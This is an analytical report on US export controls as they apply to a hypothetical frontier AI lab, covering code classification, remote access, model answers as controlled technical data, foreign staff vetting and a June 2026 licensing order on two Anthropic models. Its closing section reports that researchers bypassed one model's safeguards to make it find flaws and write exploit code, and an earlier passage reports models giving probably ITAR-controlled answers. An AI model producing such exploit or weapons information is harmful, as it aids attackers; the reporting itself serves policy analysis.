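Under the EAR, source code is software, and know-how such as a training recipe is technology. The deemed-export rule covers both, but letting a foreign employee in the United States use a compiled program isn't a deemed export.

Most training code is probably EAR99 because, as Brockmann points out, the same methods can train a translation system or a weather model. The methods' commercial value doesn't affect the classification, so export law may leave a lab free to share even its most closely guarded training method with most of the world.

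Some of a lab's code does appear on the list, and three areas need checking.

- **Chips.** Some AI companies design their own processors. The November rule covers software and technology associated with advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, so Lab X might need a licence to share a chip design with an engineer abroad who can freely read the training code that runs on it.
- **Hacking tools.** ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. A program that Lab X built to launch attacks during security tests might qualify. A general-purpose model that can write such attacks probably doesn't, because the lab didn't specially design it for them, though a version trained only for offensive work might.
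- **Encryption.** Ordinary security software often has its own entry, but exceptions usually allow its export after some paperwork.

Listed items tend to sit in the same shared code library as a lab's other code, and an engineer who can open one folder can often open them all. Lab X would do well to label its repositories by ECCN before it hires abroad, and to put the few listed ones behind separate permissions. Publishing a paper about a method lifts export controls only from what the paper discloses, so sending the unpublished code behind it out of the country still counts as an export.

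### Access through an interface

When a customer in Brazil uses Lab X's chatbot, the weights stay on Lab X's servers and only text travels. For years companies had good reason to think this was not an export of the model. BIS told cloud providers so in three advisory opinions (written answers to companies' questions).

In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that a company that rents out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In 2011 it added that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who service its systems. The 2014 opinion covered software that customers use online without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau has consistently held that remote access is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

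The three advisory opinions were still on the bureau's website in the summer of 2026. However, each addresses the facts that one company presented, and BIS can change its position. None of them addresses a service that could write an exploit or explain a weapon part to its user.

In June 2026 Commerce departed from these opinions. In a letter to Anthropic, it relied on its powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence to treat remote access to two models as a release that needed a licence. Mayer Brown says Commerce may now be claiming authority over access to AI models in general, or may have meant only to address the offensive hacking abilities of those two. Lab X could reasonably go on selling ordinary access abroad, but the opinions are now a weaker defence.

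#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this argument by giving BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

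Lawyers cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. Mayer Brown argues that Congress wouldn't consider granting an authority that BIS already had. WilmerHale adds that BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed it. This is fair evidence of what officials believed, but courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't passed, and legislators sometimes write laws to confirm an existing power. A judge would look mainly at the current statute, which authorises controls on exports of items and doesn't mention remote use.

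#### What the November 2026 rule reaches

The November rule also concerns remote access, but to chips rather than models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries, and data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

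Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

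The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach it. WilmerHale calls this notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres that are connected to work as one count together towards the threshold.

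The licence requirement also applies to whoever holds the chips later. If a data centre in Norway starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. American operators are not exempt. Centres that already exceed the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. One exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, but not systems that generate content.

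The rule doesn't generally require a licence for access to a model. If Lab X serves a Chinese-owned customer from a data centre in Virginia, it exports no chips, so the rule shouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the rule applies if Lab X rents its servers abroad. Holland & Knight points out that BIS's explanation of the rule includes data centres whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries.) Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

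This could cover a lab that trains a model abroad and then hands it to a Chinese company. Depending on what "providing" a model means, it could also cover a lab that only sells such a company a subscription. BIS counts the computing power that the Chinese companies receive, so a few office subscriptions shouldn't come near the limit, but a large customer with thousands of automated agents might. It's unclear how to count a chip that serves a Chinese-owned customer one second and a Canadian one the next.

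Lab X will notice the rule mainly through questions from its suppliers. A chip seller must ask a foreign data centre about its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), if the centre can't or won't answer, the seller must assume the worst unless it resolves the doubt first. The centre will pass those questions on to Lab X, which should know who owns its large customers and be ready to show how much they use.

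BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips in some of these arrangements, for example if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had read the 2023 rule more narrowly, but BIS says violators should report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, particularly where it appears to regulate a service that a foreign company provides. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, but it already applies.

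### Single answers

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that selling access to a chatbot may not be an export of the model, but one of its answers could still be an export of technical data. Under the ITAR, technical data is information needed to design, produce or operate a defence article, and the EAR define technology similarly. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so a working design for a missile guidance unit is technical data even if a model generated it.

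The institute tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who used to analyse items for the State Department. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be ITAR-controlled in at least one category of the Munitions List. The institute withheld the categories to avoid helping anyone get round the rules.

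The test shows that such answers are possible, but not how common they are. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was right, and a wrong design is of little use to a foreign army. The article also doesn't report how much of the information was already public, which could determine whether the rules cover it.

#### Is the information already public?

Khawam and Schnabel accept that many model answers repeat public information, which neither set of rules controls, but give three reasons why this won't always be a defence. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries, so some material on the internet may not qualify. An answer to one user is also not a publication.

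The point about combining facts is the strongest, though a prosecutor would find it hard to prove. A lab could reply that each step was in a textbook, and the agency would have to show that the combination added something controlled. The claim about individual answers is true, but it means only that a lab can't make new information public just by having a chatbot produce it. If the answer restates a published textbook, the information is still public, even if the user received it privately.

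The State Department has also taken the view that a defence service, such as helping a foreigner to design a weapon, can need a licence even if it uses only public information. A model that corrects a foreign engineer's missile design seems to do much the same work as a consultant. Whether a company can provide a defence service through software, without any employee knowing about it, is untested.

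#### Who is the exporter?

Khawam and Schnabel argue that the exporter is the company that built the model and gives the user access, and that the user is the recipient. The company decides which safeguards to use and who gets access. Because civil liability is strict, the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

BIS's 2009 opinion is a problem for this view. BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data a customer produces with it, and a lab could argue that the same is true of data its customers produce with its model. But the cloud customer in 2009 brought its own software and expertise, and the provider supplied only the machines. With a chatbot, the expertise comes from the lab's model, and the user may contribute only a question. The comparison probably fits better when a customer uploads a design and asks the model to reformat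 it.

Other tools raise the same difficulty. Engineering software helps foreign users produce detailed designs, and search engines find technical documents for them, yet the agencies don't normally treat the makers of these tools as exporters of each result. A chatbot does more of the work than either, but any rule for AI answers would need to explain when a tool's maker becomes the exporter of what it produces.

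Requiring a licence before a model answers a question would also face a First Amendment challenge. In 1990s cases over export controls on encryption code, some American judges held that code is protected speech. The government's case would be stronger for a weapon design than for a general scientific explanation.

#### What a lab can do about it

A lab can't check each answer against both export control lists. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the nationality and location of a user who may lie about both. Refusing every question about aerospace, chips or advanced manufacturing would make the model useless to engineers in those fields, who could switch to Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

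Khawam and Schnabel therefore want the government to set stricter expectations for the most dangerous fields and more flexible ones elsewhere, and to consider what foreign models can already do. Neither agency had issued authoritative guidance when they wrote. Their narrow claim that some answers are controlled technical data is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that a court would hold the lab responsible for every such answer.

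Lab X could follow the same approach without waiting for guidance. It could choose a few fields, such as missile guidance and military radar, have people who know the Munitions List question each new model, and block the kinds of answer that worry them. It should record what it tested and why it chose those limits, because agencies are usually more lenient with a company that tried to comply. It should also test the unreleased versions that its own staff use, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. If one of these versions gives controlled information to a foreign employee in the office, that could be a deemed export.

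### Moving models to the Munitions List

The government could go much further and declare advanced models to be defence articles. Lab X would then have to register with the State Department, even if it never exported anything. It would need approval to give weights or technical data to almost any foreigner, including those from close allies, with limited exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia. The State Department would normally refuse licences for China.

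Listing a model under the ITAR would also burden foreign customers. Under the EAR, a foreign product that contains a small share of controlled American parts is often exempt from American export rules. The ITAR have no such exemption, so a German carmaker that built a listed AI model into its navigation system could need American permission to export the car to Brazil.

Congress made a similar change for commercial satellites. In the 1990s American manufacturers launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and investigators concluded that two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China understand why launches failed. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the Munitions List in March 1999. Exporting a communications satellite then required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon, even if the buyer was a television company in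 a friendly country.

Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, responded by selling satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", and China launched several of them. By common industry estimates, the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from above 60% before the change to around 40% a decade later. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the rules.

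These figures probably overstate the damage. The companies reported their own losses and wanted looser rules, and the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s hurt satellite makers at about the same time. The lost sales were a small part of the industry's revenue, much of which came from the American government. Sales figures also don't show whether the controls achieved their purpose of keeping useful rocket knowledge away from China.

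A licence requirement would hurt a frontier lab more than a satellite maker. Satellite companies sell a few expensive products to known buyers and can apply for a licence for each sale. Lab X has millions of users and can't do that, so the requirement would amount to a ban for most of its foreign customers.

Those customers could also leave faster, because a developer can change models in an afternoon, while a satellite operator needed years to order a replacement. The National Law Review's July article reports that American government evaluators found one Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. It also reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so that figure doesn't represent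 the whole market.

Congress had written the satellite controls into law, so relaxing them required another law, enacted at the start of 2013. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, more than fifteen years after they left it, though exporting them to China is still banned. The executive branch could put AI models on the Munitions List without Congress, and the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing a decision to designate something as a defence article. A lab that disagreed would have to persuade the State Department, the White House or Congress to reverse the decision.

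## Employing foreign researchers under export rules

Export rules don't stop a lab from hiring foreign researchers, but they limit what it may show them. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, a company may employ any foreigner with the right work papers. It generally needs a licence only to release technology that it couldn't send to that person's country without one. A lab therefore needs to know which country the rules assign to each foreign employee and what technology that employee will see.

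### Which nationality counts

The deemed-export rules don't apply to US persons, including green-card holders. For everyone else, the EAR and the ITAR differ on which country a release counts as an export to. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), part of the EAR, counts only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.50 Export* (2022), part of the ITAR, counts every country where the person has ever been a citizen, plus any where they are now a permanent resident.

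| Researcher working in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with British permanent residence | United Kingdom | India and the United Kingdom |
| Former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian | Canada | China and Canada |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China | China and the United Kingdom |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None, because she is a US person | None |

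In an example from the BIS FAQs, an Indian researcher becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian citizenship. Releases to him still count as exports to Britain. In unclear cases a company can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

A personnel database that records only current citizenship is therefore inadequate for both EAR and ITAR compliance. Lab X would apply for EAR licences that the Indian researcher may not need. It would also miss the Canadian researcher's former Chinese citizenship, which could lead to a serious ITAR violation.

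### When the lab needs a licence

Most of what Lab X's researchers handle needs no licence, because ordinary training code is probably EAR99. The lab needs a deemed-export licence if a foreign employee will receive listed technology or source code, the list requires a licence for that person's country, and no exception applies. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Some entries have looser rules for deemed exports than for shipments abroad, so the lab has to check the exact entry.

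A researcher's current employer can create a licence requirement, but a former employer usually doesn't. BIS gives the example of an Indian engineer who once worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. An American company may hire him and needs a licence only for technology that the EAR control for India. But if he is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, BIS treats a release of technology to him as a release to his employer, which can require a licence even for technology that isn't on the Commerce Control List.

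Several Chinese universities are on the Entity List. Lab X could need a licence to show ordinary training code to a visiting professor who still works for one of them.

#### Applying to BIS

Each application covers one person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for copies of the employee's passport, visa and work authorisation, a letter of explanation, a résumé and the company's technology control plan. The letter must identify the technology by its classification number and describe where the employee will work and what they will do. "For research purposes" is not a sufficient description.

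The résumé is more intrusive than an ordinary one, listing every citizenship and permanent residency, all jobs and publications, and any military service, including compulsory service. The applicant must explain any gaps. Officials use this information to judge whether the employee might pass the technology to someone else.

BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing not to pass on the technology without authorisation, and the company must report once a year on the employee's job and immigration status. The licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and work authorisation, and BIS warns that companies often report "no change" when a visa has expired. If the employee gets a green card, the lab no longer needs the licence.

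A 1995 executive order requires the agencies to resolve a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions, so an incomplete application can take much longer. The guidelines don't give a typical time. Lab X might allow three months for a complete application, and more for a Chinese national whose research touches on military subjects. It must keep the employee away from the controlled work in the meantime.

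#### The ITAR and Chinese nationals

To give a foreign employee access to ITAR technical data, a lab applies to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) for a DSP-5 licence. DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012) ended the occasional requirement for a second authorisation for the same employee. Barley Snyder, a law firm, advises companies to prevent foreign employees who don't need technical data from accessing any of it.

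Licences are much harder to get for Chinese nationals. The ITAR set a policy of denying licences for China, along with countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to the copy of the rule on FindLaw. A lab can apply, but shouldn't plan on approval. The policy also affects a former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian, since a release to her counts as an export to both China and Canada.

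The same rule requires anyone who knows of a proposed or actual transfer to one of these countries to tell DDTC immediately. Companies can usually choose whether to report their own export violations. But if one of Lab X's internal models gave a Chinese employee a controlled weapon design, the lab would probably have to report it, even if neither the employee nor the lab intended the release.

### A technology control plan for a lab

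A lab under a FOCI agreement may need a technology control plan to satisfy DCSA. BIS also expects one from a company that applies for a deemed-export licence, and a lab with foreign staff could use one even if it never applies. BIS looks for six elements in the plan, which a frontier lab might adapt as follows.

| Element | What Lab X could do |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | Make one executive responsible, with authority to delay a project |
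| Physical security | Keep controlled work in rooms that only authorised staff can enter |
| Information security | Put listed code, weights and sensitive tests behind separate permissions |
| Personnel screening | Check export status and vet staff according to their access |
| Training | Teach researchers that a chat, a screen share or a model's answer can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Test each year whether people can open files they shouldn't |

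A licence application may also need evidence that the plan matches the workplace. Mondaq's *Guide to Foreign Person Deemed Export Licenses* suggests providing a map that shows the employee's desk, and photographs of the areas where the company uses or stores controlled technology. An open-plan AI lab could find this awkward, since a colleague's screen may be visible from the next desk.

#### Access tiers

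Just Security recommends vetting that depends on how much harm a person's access could cause. Lab X could divide its technical work into four tiers.

| Access | Vetting | Limits for foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| Released products and ordinary training code | Export status and government restriction lists | Usually none |
| Listed code, such as some chip designs and hacking tools | The same, plus a check of the exact classification | A licence if their country requires one |
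| Unreleased models and tests for dangerous capabilities | A review of foreign contacts and business ties | Logged access, with Chinese nationals excluded from tests meant to produce weapons information |
| Raw weights and the controls that disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuing checks, modelled on the government's clearance guidelines | Decisions case by case, plus any licence requirement |

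Vetting (second column) estimates whether someone is likely to misuse their access, and export status (third column) determines whether the lab needs permission to grant it. A trusted French researcher may still need a licence, while a US citizen with a secret stake in a Chinese competitor needs no licence but should never be able to copy the weights.

A Just Security article suggests borrowing the ITAR's test for "substantive contacts", citing it as a precedent for not judging employees by nationality alone. In eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, these contacts include regular travel to an embargoed country, continuing contact with its nationals, and a salary from there. But the exemption covers employees of foreign organisations abroad that already have American approval to receive an item, so Lab X couldn't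 use it to give ITAR data to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco.

The test would also need changes before a lab could use it fairly. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and under the rule, contacts in China create a presumption of risk unless DDTC decides otherwise (eCFR). If Lab X copied the rule exactly, almost every Chinese employee would fail. It could instead look for contacts that give someone a reason or opportunity to pass on technology, such as undisclosed payments, a second job or a relative in a military research institute.

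#### Logging what models produce

In most industries, a company can see from its access logs who opened a controlled file. Just Security argues that AI labs should also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. These logs can deter misuse and help the lab reconstruct an accidental release.

However, an employee may have read an answer by the time it appears in the log, and the log can't undo that release. Lab X could therefore block certain kinds of answers for staff who can't lawfully receive them, as well as logging conversations. It would need to base the filter on export status, so that a US person running a weapons test could see an answer that a foreign colleague couldn't.

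The logs could come to hold controlled information. Any foreign persons on Lab X's safety monitoring team might receive technical data just by reviewing flagged conversations. The lab should restrict access to the logs in the same way as access to the tests that produced them.

### A lab with 1,000 technical staff

Suppose Lab X has 1,000 technical staff: 600 US citizens, 150 permanent residents and 250 foreign persons, of whom 100 are Chinese nationals. Assume for now that none of the other 150 foreign persons has ever been a citizen or permanent resident of a country on the ITAR denial list, and that none of the Chinese nationals has permanent residence elsewhere.

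| Group | Number | Eligible for a personnel clearance? | ITAR data without a licence? | Listed EAR technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 600 | Yes | Yes | No licence |
| Permanent residents | 150 | No | Yes | No licence |
| Foreign persons from other countries | 150 | No | No, but the lab can apply | Depends on the item and country |
| Chinese nationals | 100 | No | No, and DDTC would normally refuse | Often needs a licence |

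At most 600 people could hold clearances, and far fewer would, since the lab can't clear staff whose work doesn't require one. The lab could show ITAR data to 750 people without a licence, because that group also includes 150 permanent residents. These residents could work on an unclassified radar project but would have to leave if the customer classified it.

The other 250 would need a licence to access ITAR data. Lab X could apply for DSP-5 licences for 150 of them, but would have to keep the 100 Chinese nationals away from the data.

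If 12 of the 150 are former Chinese citizens with Canadian or Australian passports, Lab X would have to keep 112 people away from ITAR data, although only 100 would count as Chinese under the EAR. It would need separate access lists for the two sets of rules.

The lab can reduce its licensing workload by limiting who has access. Suppose its shared code library contains one folder that requires a licence to share with Chinese nationals but not with other employees. If all 1,000 employees can open the library, the lab needs a licence for each of its 100 Chinese nationals and must file 100 reports a year. If it restricts the folder to the 20 engineers who use it, four of whom are Chinese nationals, it needs only four licences.

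### How many researchers are foreign?

No frontier lab seems to publish how many foreign persons it employs. The usual estimates cover the wider field and don't measure foreign-person status. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security.

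Many of those people are not foreign persons under export rules, because some have become citizens or permanent residents and others are Americans who studied abroad, for example at Oxford. If all 400 of Lab X's non-citizens and half of its 600 citizens were born or educated abroad, the lab would match the 70% figure, though only 25% of its staff would be foreign persons.

Just Security also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. The article reports that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had undergraduate degrees from China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures are based on where people studied, so they don't establish citizenship either.

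The article's 38% figure may mix up two groups. MacroPolo's widely reported edition based on NeurIPS 2022 gave about 47% for top researchers worldwide and 38% for those working at US institutions. The article also reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions, which can't easily describe the whole field, given how many AI researchers work in China. The evidence supports the claim that American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad, but not a precise estimate of how many researchers a lab would lose if it excluded foreign persons.

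### Legal limits on screening

Export rules give a lab a reason to ask about citizenship, but federal law limits how it can use the answer. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have this protection, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 separately bars discrimination based on national origin.

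The immigration statute leaves out permanent residents who put off applying for citizenship after they become eligible, but eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* still treats them as domestic. A lab can therefore show ITAR data to someone who has held a green card for 20 years, even if that person couldn't use the immigration statute to challenge a refusal to hire them.

#### The SpaceX case

Employers often hire only citizens, or only citizens and green-card holders, because they mistakenly believe export rules require it. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX had cited export law in its job advertisements and public statements. The department replied that refugees and asylees are US persons too, so the company needed no licence to employ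 them on controlled work.

SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the administrative court hearing the case, and a federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings in November 2023. The Justice Department moved to drop the case in February 2025, after the change of administration. No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The statute remains in force, so a lab that copied the alleged practice would still face legal risk, even if the current government seems unlikely to sue.

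A lab can also break the law by asking for the wrong documents. General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports. The State Department's guidance on licensing foreign employees includes a footnote about discrimination law, but Export Law Blog called it "oddly vague".

Lab X should keep its export check separate from the form that confirms a new employee's right to work. It should ask every applicant for a controlled role whether they are a US person under the export rules, and explain that refugees and asylees can answer yes. Only those who answer no need to give details of their nationality.

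#### Vetting beyond export status

Deeper vetting also creates a legal risk, because much of it would apply to US citizens. If Lab X investigated Chinese-born Americans more thoroughly than other staff in the same tier, those employees could sue for national-origin discrimination. The Civil Rights Act has an exception for jobs that require clearance under a federal security programme, but a lab's own vetting scheme probably wouldn't qualify. A safer scheme would ask everyone in a tier about the same conduct, such as outside employment, foreign payments and unexplained travel.

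State law adds further limits. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to employers that hire an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must describe the investigation in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. If the employer breaks these rules, the person can sue for their losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

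These requirements suit ordinary background checks better than counterintelligence. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. If a report explains why investigators suspect someone, it could reveal their sources or warn a spy.

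Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive AI jobs. But those procedures let applicants use a copy of the report to correct mistakes, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Investigators who search Chinese records for common surnames could easily make that mistake, so any federal exception should give applicants another way to challenge errors.

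### Government help with vetting

Federal agencies have records that a private employer can't see, and the administration has offered to help companies vet personnel. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. Under section 4(c), these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and improving data-centre security.

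The memorandum requires the agencies to develop partnerships but only allows them to include vetting, so they could comply without vetting anyone. Its implementation depends on available funding, and companies have no right to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) emphasises that joining is voluntary.

Government vetting could ease the problem with California's law. An agency could check an employee against classified records and send the lab only a recommendation, which would keep the sensitive information out of a private investigator's report. But if the lab removed an employee on that advice, neither of them could judge whether it was right. The agency should therefore let employees appeal, as applicants for clearances usually can.

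The 120-day deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October 2026. No agency seems to have announced a vetting service for labs, though agencies may have made private arrangements. Other government work with AI companies has moved faster. In September, ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was planning an AI centre and that the CIA had set up an office for corporate partners, which had already worked with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. These changes might help a lab find the right official, but they aren't evidence that anyone will vet its staff.

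Lab X shouldn't rely on the offer when it plans its hiring. The clearance system already takes months to process government contractors, and a new service would probably compete with it for investigators.

### Excluding foreign staff or vetting them

Administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but left the ban out of a June executive order because industry objected, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. That month, a licensing order briefly had a similar effect at Anthropic by stopping its foreign staff from using two of its models.

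The argument for exclusion is strongest for model weights, because a lab can't get them back once someone has copied them. An employee with a clean record and no wish to help China might still have parents there whom officials could threaten, and Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work. Vetting might miss a threat that begins after hiring. Exclusion is also simple to apply and would greatly reduce the risk that a model's answer becomes a deemed export.

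The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google, shows that the danger is real. According to federal prosecutors, he copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year, while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. They also said that a colleague had scanned his badge so that he would appear to be at the office when he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A ban on Chinese nationals might have prevented the theft, but so might better checks on outside jobs and file copying.

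A ban would also exclude many people who pose no threat. A quarter of Lab X's technical staff would have to stop working on its most advanced models, and many of them would probably leave. Just Security warns that their main alternative is China, which actively recruits researchers. Those who moved there would take years of experience with them, and export rules can't remove that knowledge.

Export status is also a poor way to identify people who are vulnerable to pressure. The 150 permanent residents at Lab X might include dozens of Chinese citizens with the same family ties as colleagues on work visas, but a ban based on export status wouldn't cover them. If Lab X extended the ban to them on its own initiative, it could violate the law against citizenship discrimination. A ban also wouldn't stop American-born spies such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who passed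 secrets to Moscow for years while holding clearances.

Graded vetting has weaknesses too. There seems to be no public evidence on how well private labs identify risky employees, and a lab has a commercial reason to approve a researcher it badly needs. Even the government's much more intrusive vetting missed Ames and Hanssen. A lab that adopts graded vetting should let its security staff refuse someone access even if the research manager who wants to hire them objects.

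On balance, graded vetting is better than exclusion for most work, including ordinary use of unreleased models. Exclusion makes sense for a few tasks, particularly tests meant to draw out weapons information, because Lab X is unlikely to get ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. For raw weights, nationality matters less than making sure no one can copy them alone. Lab X could require two people to approve every transfer and limit how much data can leave the servers, and these controls would also apply to its 600 citizens.

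## Complying with a sudden licensing order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

A lab that classifies its technology and vets its staff carefully can still become subject to a new licence requirement overnight. On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter imposing one on two models it had released three days earlier.

### The order, date by date

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

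Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Until further notice, it required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

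The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic talked with officials almost daily and trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method of bypassing safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

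On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

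The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Open to a small group of partners |
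| 12 June | First letter | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Second letter | Still off | Available to listed US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Still off | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Open to users worldwide | Open to approved US organisations |

Mythos 5 stayed restricted in practice. On 30 June Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. In July, National Law Review still described the model as limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic had always chosen its Mythos 5 customers carefully, but it now seemed to need the government's agreement to add one, even though the formal licence requirement had ended.

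### Two accounts of why it happened

Both sides trace the order to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that every model it had tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

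A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

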